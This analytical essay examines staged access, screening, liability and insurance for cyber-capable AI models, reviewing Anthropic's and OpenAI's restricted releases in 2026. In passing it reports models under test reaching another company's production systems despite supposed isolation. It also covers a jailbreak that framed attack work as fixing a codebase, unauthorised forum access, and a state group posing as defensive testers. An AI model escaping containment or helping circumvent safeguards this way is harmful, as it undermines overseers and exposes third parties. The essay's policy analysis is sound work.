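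Developers may also learn nothing from a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something from n users is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something and α is less than 1. If α is 1/2, a trial with a quarter of that number has a 50% chance of being informative. The best size for a trial increases with the value of what developers could learn and decreases with the expected harm from each tester.

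If the expected harm were below $10, they would skip the trial and release to everyone, because users would benefit immediately and the developer could still withdraw the algorithm if it proved harmful. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify staged access. The expected harm must be large enough that immediate release looks like a mistake, and there must be a real chance that a trial will show otherwise.

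#### Who should decide when the trial ends?

A developer that bears little of the harm will tend to release too early or to too many people. In the example, a developer that ignored harm to others would count only the $10 benefit and release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the number of users in the first period, then decide from the results whether to allow wider release. In their model, this works even if the regulator doesn't know how risky the developer thinks its algorithm is. A tax on the harm that occurs would work only if the developer shared the regulator's estimate of the risk, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little.

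They also consider a release that nobody can reverse. Anything the regulator learns afterward then comes too late to change the decision, so it should allow the algorithm if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. This case fits a developer that gives its testers the model's weights.

#### What trusted partners can't reveal

Guerreiro and colleagues mention Project Glasswing as an example of a trial meant to produce information about risk. But the testers in their model come from a population of identical households, while Anthropic selected its partners. A developer that chooses partners for their trustworthiness will learn little about m, the base rate of misuse, because a lack of misuse among them mostly confirms that it chose them well.

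Trusted partners can still teach the developer a lot about B and some of what determines H. They can show how many flaws the model finds, how many of its exploits work, how long repairs take and whether other tools find the same flaws. They can also test how easily someone could get around the model's safeguards.

To learn about m, the developer would have to admit people more like the public, which would weaken the defenders' head start. Even then, a small trial would probably miss rare misusers. A successful trial with trusted partners may therefore be a good reason to admit more partners like them, but it is a much weaker reason to admit everyone.

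## Would it be better to allow access and act after misuse?

Screening and staged access turn away people who have done nothing wrong. A developer could instead admit everyone, monitor their use of the model and remove anyone caught misusing it. Prosecutors could then charge the misuser, and victims could sue the misuser or the developer.

Measures taken after misuse fall mainly on people who have done harm. A consultant who wants to search a hospital's software gets the model when she asks for it, and the developer doesn't have to guess whether she is honest. The developer can also act on evidence that an application form would not provide. A fraudster can describe himself as a marketing assistant, but the developer may later see him writing to hundreds of pensioners while posing as their bank.

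### How much harm comes before removal?

Removing a misuser after his first detected offence prevents only the harm he would have done afterwards. Suppose each offence causes losses of D and the developer detects each one with probability d. A misuser who keeps offending until he is removed commits 1/d offences on average, including the detected one. The expected harm before removal is therefore D/d, which replaces H in the test for open access.

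In the original example with a million applicants, 100 misusers would each cause $1 million of losses. Suppose each would do so through 100 frauds of $10,000. If the developer detects one fraud in five and removes whoever committed it, the average misuser commits five frauds and causes $50,000 of losses. Together, the 100 misusers cause $5 million of losses, while the legitimate users prevent $99.99 million.

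| How misuse happens | Losses per misuser | Net effect of admitting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 frauds, and the developer detects 1 in 5 | $50,000 | Gain of $94.99 million |
| 100 frauds, and the developer detects 1 in 50 | About $434,000 | Gain of about $57 million |
| 100 frauds, the developer detects 1 in 5, and each misuser opens nine new accounts after removal | About $500,000 | Gain of about $50 million |
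| One attack, which the developer discovers afterwards | $1 million | Loss of $10,000 |

If the developer detects one fraud in five, removing the misusers it catches is enough to justify open access even with almost 2,000 misusers per million applicants. Removal can also make screening unnecessary, since the check that stopped 90 misusers and 49,995 legitimate users would now prevent only $4.5 million of harm while losing $5 million in benefits. Monitoring also hurts some innocent users, as Anthropic's overturned bans show, but wrongly removing 1% of legitimate users would cost only about $1 million.

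Acting after misuse suits fraud because a fraudster usually has to repeat it to make much money, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Victims may also get some of their money back, for instance if a bank reverses a payment. The harm from other crimes, such as ransomware, is harder to undo. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis of what AI-powered cyberattacks cost the economy, Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021 and the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023. Ransomware victims also have to pay for disruption, lawyers and recovery, so they would be worse off even if the police got the ransom back.

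If a misuser does all his damage in one attack, removing him afterwards prevents none of it, so the developer can help only by recognising his preparations and stopping him first. If it stopped one attack in five this way, losses in the example would fall to $80 million and open access would be better than refusal by $19.99 million. When misuse could cause a catastrophe, open access is justified only if misusers are much rarer. In the earlier biology example, stopping nine attacks in ten would raise the break-even rate only from about 1 misuser in 100,000 applicants to about 1 in 10,000.

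Once the developer has published the weights, it also cannot remove a misuser's access. A fraudster who has downloaded the model can commit all 100 frauds unless the police stop him, and the developer has no records to help them find him.

### Shavell's conditions

A developer can close an account without knowing the misuser's real name or proving anything in court. Lawsuits require much more, and they prevent harm mainly by giving people a reason to avoid causing it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when society should rely on that threat and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. He identifies four considerations:

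- Knowledge: liability leaves decisions about safety to the people who create a risk, so it works best when they understand the risk better than the authorities do.
- Ability to pay: people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.
- Escape: people also take too little care if they expect that nobody will sue them.
- Administrative cost: lawsuits cost money only after harm has happened, while officials have to enforce safety rules all the time.

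Shavell was comparing lawsuits with government regulation. An access restriction is similar to regulation because it applies before anyone has done harm, although the developer usually sets it. The table applies his conditions to the three parties whom a court might hold responsible for an attack:

| | Misuser | Developer | Owner of the attacked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows his own plans | Knows the model but not each user's plans | Knows its own defences but not what attackers can do with a new model |
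| Ability to pay | Usually poor compared with the harm | Good for most attacks, poor for a catastrophe | Varies, and may be poor if many customers suffer |
| Escape | Often hidden or abroad | Easy to find, but hard to connect to the attack | Easy for its customers to find |
| Administrative cost | High, because someone has to identify him | High, because experts will dispute what the model contributed | Lower, because the attack happened on its systems |

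When the person who might cause an accident knows the most about the risk, that favours liability, because a driver, for example, can use what he knows to avoid a crash. A misuser knows the most about his own plans, but he wants to cause the harm. Courts could try to deter him by raising damages to offset his chance of escaping liability. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, explains that if injurers pay with probability q, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. If victims successfully sue only 1 attacker in 50, that attacker would have to pay $50 million for an attack that did $1 million of harm. Few criminals have that much money, which is one reason to threaten them with prison as well. Neither threat is likely to deter hackers who work for a hostile state and never leave it.

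Developers are easier to sue than attackers and have more money. But a victim may not know which model an attacker used, or be able to show that the attack would have failed without it. A government may also know things about the risk that the developer doesn't, such as which groups are planning attacks. In that case, a developer could underestimate the danger even if it expected to pay for all the harm.

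System owners suffer much of the harm from an attack, so they have a reason to protect themselves even without the threat of a lawsuit. They have less reason to prevent harm to other people. A hospital might save money by postponing a security fix, but its patients would suffer if someone published their records.

The administrative costs of liability can be high enough to change the decision. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Fully compensating the victims of 100 attacks in the original example would therefore cost at least $100 million in administration, on top of the $100 million paid to victims. By Wybitul's estimate, identity checks for all million applicants would cost less than $2 million. Liability compares better if the threat of a lawsuit prevents most of the attacks, because prevented attacks lead to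 no legal fees.

#### Why rules and liability can work together

Shavell's conditions rarely all favour the same policy. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he studies how rules and liability work when society can use both. In the model, each party spends x on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm h, society wants the party to minimise

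x + p(x)h

A party with assets y, which expects a lawsuit with probability q after an accident, instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, its model could help someone cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that victims could sue. The developer would choose its safeguards as if the catastrophe would cost $50 billion, a twentieth of the real figure.

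Rules avoid this problem, but a regulator that can't assess each party separately has to apply one standard to everyone. The best single standard suits a party of average risk, so it requires too much care from safer parties and too little from more dangerous ones.

In an invented example, a weak model could help someone cause $16 million of harm, and a strong model from another developer could help someone cause $100 million. If either developer spends x million dollars on safeguards, the probability of an attack is 1/(1 + x), so $1 million halves it and $9 million reduces it to a tenth. The table gives the combined expected cost of safeguards and attacks for both models:

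| Policy | Victims sue 64% of the time | Victims sue 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $26.7 million | $48.9 million |
| Best single rule | $28.5 million | $28.5 million |
| Best rule combined with liability | $26.5 million | $28.5 million |

When victims usually sue, the best policy combines liability with a rule that requires $3 million of safeguards. Without liability, the best rule would require $6.6 million, which is wasteful for the weak model. The regulator can lower the standard because the strong model's developer will spend $7 million anyway to avoid lawsuits. When victims rarely sue, that developer would spend only $2 million without a rule, so the regulator has to require $6.6 million again, and liability adds nothing.

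By the same reasoning, when misuse causes moderate harm and leaves evidence, developers could restrict access lightly and rely on liability and removal to deal with the misuse that still occurs. This would not work for a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and removal would come too late. Shavell likewise concludes that society should control ordinary risks mainly through liability but directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

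### Should developers pay for their users' misuse?

Most of the legal debate is about how readily courts should make developers pay. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, says that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. (Tort law lets injured people sue for damages.) Courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. If it is, its developer could be strictly liable for some defects. Rules and industry standards can influence what courts consider reasonable, according to an article in Lawfare. If most developers verified the users of their strongest cyber models, a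 victim could cite this when suing one that didn't.

Some people want developers to face stricter liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took precautions. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* discusses misuse using the example of a shooting spree. The shooter can cause far more harm than he could ever pay for, so the essay proposes making the seller of the gun pay most of the rest, which would give sellers a reason to know their customers. Shavell also lists liability for a party with some control over the injurer as a response to injurers who can't pay.

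Ramakrishnan worries about strict liability mainly because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose there are 50 misusers among the million applicants, so that open access prevents about $100 million of losses and causes $50 million. If the developer earns only $20 million from its users, it would owe $30 million more than it earned under strict liability. It would refuse everyone, even though open access would reduce net losses by about $50 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing and could release the model.

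But negligence law can also lead to too much access. With 200 misusers, open access would cause about $100 million more in losses than it would prevent, yet a careful developer would still earn $20 million by releasing the model. Shavell explains that courts usually judge how carefully someone carries out an activity, not how much of it they do. This problem would be smaller if courts treated giving a dangerous model to the wrong people as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is flexible enough to cover such cases.

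*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the opposite approach, which would protect developers that join a private governance scheme from tort claims over users' misuse. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of their models and for breaches of statutes. In Shavell's terms, this is close to relying on rules alone. Its success would depend on the quality of the scheme's standards, because the threat of lawsuits would give developers little reason to exceed them.

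#### When nobody can pay

Insurance can help with moderate losses. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful developers are, it can charge careless ones more, which preserves the incentive to take care. If it can't, full coverage weakens that incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

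Courts could make developers take such risks seriously by charging them for near misses. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes punitive damages when a system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, a developer would have to pay an extra $1 billion for each near miss to reflect the full risk. This might work for a large developer, but a court would have to estimate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and a catastrophe could come before any near miss.

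Liability may also discourage developers from looking for misuse. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, since what they find could help a claimant. This is a serious problem for a policy of admitting everyone and removing offenders, because that policy relies on developers to search their own records. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough by itself and calls for government or independent experts to check developers' work beforehand.

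### Can stronger liability make an attacker hurry?

Courts can also make the owners of attacked systems pay for more of the harm, so that they work harder to prevent it. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how this liability interacts with giving defenders early access to an AI model. He models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs the ones it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in.

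Early access lets the bank fix vulnerabilities before an attack can begin, and liability affects how hard it works during that time. If the bank must pay for all the harm from a breach, it may spend more on extra defence than society saves in expected harm. The bank would count the whole loss when deciding how much to spend, but an attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to attack sooner.

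An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a breach would cause $10 million of harm, and the attacker hurries only if he expects the bank to spend $2 million on defence:

| Bank spends | Chance of a breach if the attacker takes his time | Chance of a breach if he hurries |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% | 40% |
| $2 million | 15% | 25% |

If the bank has to pay for half of the harm, it spends $1 million on defence. Spending another $1 million would reduce the expected harm by $1.5 million, but the bank would save only $750,000. The attacker takes his time, and the total expected cost is $4 million, with $1 million spent on defence and $3 million of harm.

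If the bank has to pay for all the harm, the extra $1 million of defence is worth buying. The attacker expects this and hurries, so the chance of a breach is 25% and the total expected cost is $4.5 million. If the bank cut its spending while he was hurrying, its expected cost would rise to $5 million. As with the analyst who learned which server was infected, a better-prepared defender can end up worse off because of how the attacker responds.

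Early access weakens this effect because the attacker can't use the model yet, even if he wants to hurry. Gans finds that as early access gets longer, liability should stay the same or increase. If early access lasts long enough, full liability is best in the main case he studies, where the bank starts with little exposure. But other people have to wait for the model, and if the delay harms them enough, a shorter period with partial liability can be better.

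In Gans's analysis, when liability and release timing are chosen together, the best policy can be to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it immediately. More valuable wider access strengthens the case for both a shorter period of early access and weaker liability. A government that wants to release a model to the public sooner might therefore also have to reduce what banks pay after a breach, although this could look like excusing them just as the risk increases.

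These results depend on the bank's low initial exposure, so they may not apply to a hospital whose software already has hundreds of unrepaired flaws. They also concern liability that makes a defender work harder, so they don't show how much a developer should pay for its users' misuse.

Gans also concludes that as models get better at finding vulnerabilities, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, but the period of early access doesn't necessarily need to be longer. A better model makes the attacker more dangerous once he has it, but it also lets the bank find more of its vulnerabilities in each week before he does.

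## What have the restricted releases of 2026 shown?

Staged access works only if defenders use their head start, misusers don't gain access, and attackers can't find an equally good model elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that find and exploit software flaws, so there is now some evidence on each condition.

### Who got access, and on what evidence?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It also describes one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to start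 repairs before then, so it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where a successful attack on the code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more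 than 100 million people. Anthropic was selecting mainly for a large B. It also required each new partner to meet its security standards before getting the model.

A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, went to a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. From then on, Anthropic mostly restricted abilities rather than whole models. In August it let business customers run Mythos 5 on their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but doesn't let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer, because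 someone who receives only a patch can't steer the model towards an attack. The safety of this arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. The table draws on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
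|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a record of security testing, plus background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems |
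| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

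Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards block most cyber work for unvetted users, although these users can still review code and patch known problems. These safeguards now matter more than the choice of model. On Anthropic's test of multistage attacks, the public model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic has since launched Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

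OpenAI restricted access in a similar way through Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter, OpenAI had previously mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber on the same basis.

### The June suspension

The US government imposed the strictest restriction of the year. After a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic understood the method to consist essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were relatively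 simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the order prevented very little harm. Otherwise, the jailbreak could have given the public some of what Glasswing was meant to withhold. Riegler and colleagues point out that nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do.

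The government lifted the order on 30 June, after researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The government attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, but its notice about Mythos 5 mentions only a set of US organisations, so the partners abroad may have waited longer.

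Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time. This is essentially a test of uplift, and it would have given both sides something to measure in June. However, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners are writing the scale, which would be used to judge Anthropic's own models.

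According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning during the suspension and had no remedy under their contracts. For about three weeks, B was close to zero for legitimate users who had no comparable tool.

### Did defenders gain?

Firefox is the clearest success. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed for version 150, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks. But Mozilla ran Mythos Preview inside a system that generated tests, removed duplicates, checked patches and fed them into releases, so the twelvefold increase can't be credited to the model alone unless the earlier search had the same support.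 Mozilla also had enough staff to act on the results, and it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April.

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the partners' figures come from only 33 reports. With about 200 partners, the total would be roughly five times higher if the rest found nearly as much as those that reported. Partners that found more may have been more likely to report, in which case a factor of five is too high. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that organisations sorted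 their findings in different ways.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about one for every 14 verified flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, and some partners may not have reported their repairs, so the share repaired could be higher, but most of the flaws probably remained open.

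#### The backlog in open-source software

Volunteers, who maintain many open-source programs, had the most trouble keeping up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed across 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

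The backlog has grown since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written by the security company's researcher Patrick Garrity, compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
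| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. The rise in duplicates suggests that other people were finding many of the same flaws while the reports were pending. Some of those people may be attackers, which is a problem for a policy based on a head start.

The project as a whole has led to more than the 217 fixes that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported from the analysis. The ledger tracks Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects, and 217 can't include all of Mozilla's 271 repairs. Garrity himself has found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that he can attribute to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and he notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. But missing records are unlikely to explain a gap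 between 217 and nearly 38,000.

Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its assessed findings are real. In October it launched a free scanner for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess 9. Results from one project may not be typical, but these show that the 94.2% figure may not apply to reports that nobody has checked first.

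#### Why finding more flaws may not help

Pesoli and colleagues explain the backlog by dividing the cost of a repair into stages. Leaving out the cost of proving that a flaw is exploitable, their formula for the cost of one accepted repair is

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

where C_G is the cost of generating reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing patches and tests, and C_T of the maintainers' review and release work. N is the number of reports and π is the share that describe genuine flaws.

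Suppose a model generates 1,000 reports for $50,000, and half are genuine. Checking a report takes 2 hours, preparing a repair takes 4 and the maintainers' work takes 10, all at $100 an hour. The total is $950,000, or $1,900 per repair. If the model became free, each repair would still cost $1,800. And if one maintainer with 20 hours a week had to review all 500 repairs, she would need almost five years. In the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues calculated, she would finish 48. (The figures are invented.)

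At this stage, a second maintainer would help this project much more than a better model. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It has since set up a fund of $35 million in credits, mainly for patching open-source software. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that Glasswing hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced a programme to send engineers to help protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Models can write patches too, but two security companies cited by The Hacker News warn that these patches can introduce new risks, so somebody still has to review them.

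### Did the restrictions keep misusers out?

Members of a private online forum reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, despite the restriction on access. No harm from misuse is known to have resulted. A state that got in the same way would have had good reason to keep quiet, so one reported case is weak evidence of how many there were.

The October tiers at least make it possible to see what a misuser would get. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attack challenges, with five attempts at each:

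| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can safely offer these abilities to more defenders. The results support this for Defense Access, where the model withholds most of what an attacker would want. Even there, a misuser can try again after a failure. The four completed attempts could all come from one challenge, but if each came from a different one, a persistent misuser could complete 40% of the challenges.

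Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing in this test, and the model did as well as it did without safeguards. That is reasonable for a tier whose users simulate attacks for a living, but it means that security depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic admits and how closely it monitors them. It makes sense that Anthropic asks for much stronger evidence for this tier, because H is larger when the model refuses less.

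Some of the evidence applicants submit may be easier to fake than it looks. A testing firm can qualify for review with a professional accreditation, membership of an established security body, or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. As models make vulnerabilities easier to find, more misusers can earn such credits, so a credit becomes less useful for distinguishing them from legitimate users. Organisations also attest to their own background checks and security controls, and a front company could do the same. Applicants must still pass a business check, and a credit doesn't guarantee approval.

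Anthropic normally requires users in the programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt. Suspicious patterns in those organisations' accounts will be harder to investigate later.

Outside proof that a user is legitimate is better than the user's own claim in the conversation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Anthropic's coding tool by presenting its work as defensive security testing. The tool did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

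Controls on customers also do not prevent harm from a developer's own use of a model. In July, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, but the models reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to poor containment.

### Could attackers use something else?

On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

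| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models were clearly better, especially at writing exploits, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do. A misuser without special access would face those safeguards, while the safeguards on Kimi K3, the open-weight model, didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3 might therefore already be more useful to that misuser.

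The institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that is right, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

Kimi K3 came slightly before that range and had caught up on some tasks more than others. In the institute's earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference from Kimi K3's one success could easily be chance. But on exploits, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome. Restricting exploit writing may therefore remain useful for months after restricting attacks on poorly defended networks has lost most of its value.

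#### The model and the system around it

Riegler and colleagues argue that comparing models in this way misses part of the danger, because an attacker's ability also depends on the software around the model. They tested a very small open-weight model on a program with nine planted weaknesses. With specially written tools, the system found all nine. Without them, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it cited the right line of code for two.

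In the AgentFlow project, researchers used a computer to search for better ways to organise AI agents. Among publicly ranked systems using the same model, success on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80%. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten.

This weakens the case for restricting one model, but perhaps less than it seems. The small model succeeded only because experts had built most of the ability into the tools, and AgentFlow needed 192 specialised processors for a week. A state could obtain both the expertise and the processors, but a petty criminal probably couldn't. Access restrictions would then mainly stop less capable misusers, who are also the ones identity checks deter best. Riegler and colleagues regard restricting models as necessary but not sufficient.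 They want whoever builds and controls the surrounding system to have a duty to assess what it can do, which they think current law doesn't clearly require.

Attackers often don't need new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, by abusing login credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Restricting access to Mythos 5 doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

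On the other hand, working exploits for well-defended products are scarce and valuable. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone. If a model let people who can't afford such exploits produce them, H could rise a great deal, even though most attackers would keep using their current methods.

### What would a comparison group add?

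These figures don't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity credits Anthropic with finding. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. Most new vulnerabilities may go unexploited anyway, so interpreting the figure requires at least a comparison with the exploitation rate for similar flaws found by other means.

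Glasswing partners are hard to compare with other companies because Anthropic chose organisations that many people depend on, and companies like Apple and Microsoft already had large security teams. Their products might have become safer than others even without Mythos Preview. Comparing partners before and after they joined is not enough either, because public models were improving at the same time. Claude Security, then based on a public Opus model, helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine.

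Anthropic could have learned much more from the June expansion. It could have admitted a random half of the 150 new organisations in the first month and the rest three months later, then compared how many flaws each half repaired and how many break-ins each half suffered. Since many organisations had to wait anyway, this need not have reduced the number admitted. The experiment could have excluded those that were too important to delay.

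Even a well-run experiment of this kind would measure only how early access affected partners, not what misusers would have done with the model, because neither half of the group would include misusers. The June suspension of Fable 5 came closest to testing open access, since the model went from public to unavailable and back. But it had been out for only a few days, it had strong safeguards, and legitimate users and misusers lost access at the same time. Any change in attacks over three weeks would also have been hard to separate from normal variation.

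### Who chooses the defenders?

Access to the best models now gives a security company an advantage over its rivals, as talent and data do. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get that advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were among Anthropic's launch partners, while competitors outside the programme had to work with weaker models. Anthropic also sells its own security product, so it may be vetting its competitors.

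Exclusion most harms defenders who have nobody else to protect them, such as a hospital with custom software. A joint report by three security groups, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The access rules have loosened. In April, the consultant who wanted to search a hospital's software could not apply for Glasswing on her own. Since October, she has been able to apply for Defense Access as an individual, using a passport and a selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Under the earlier version of the programme, a researcher writing in AppSec Santa described a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon.

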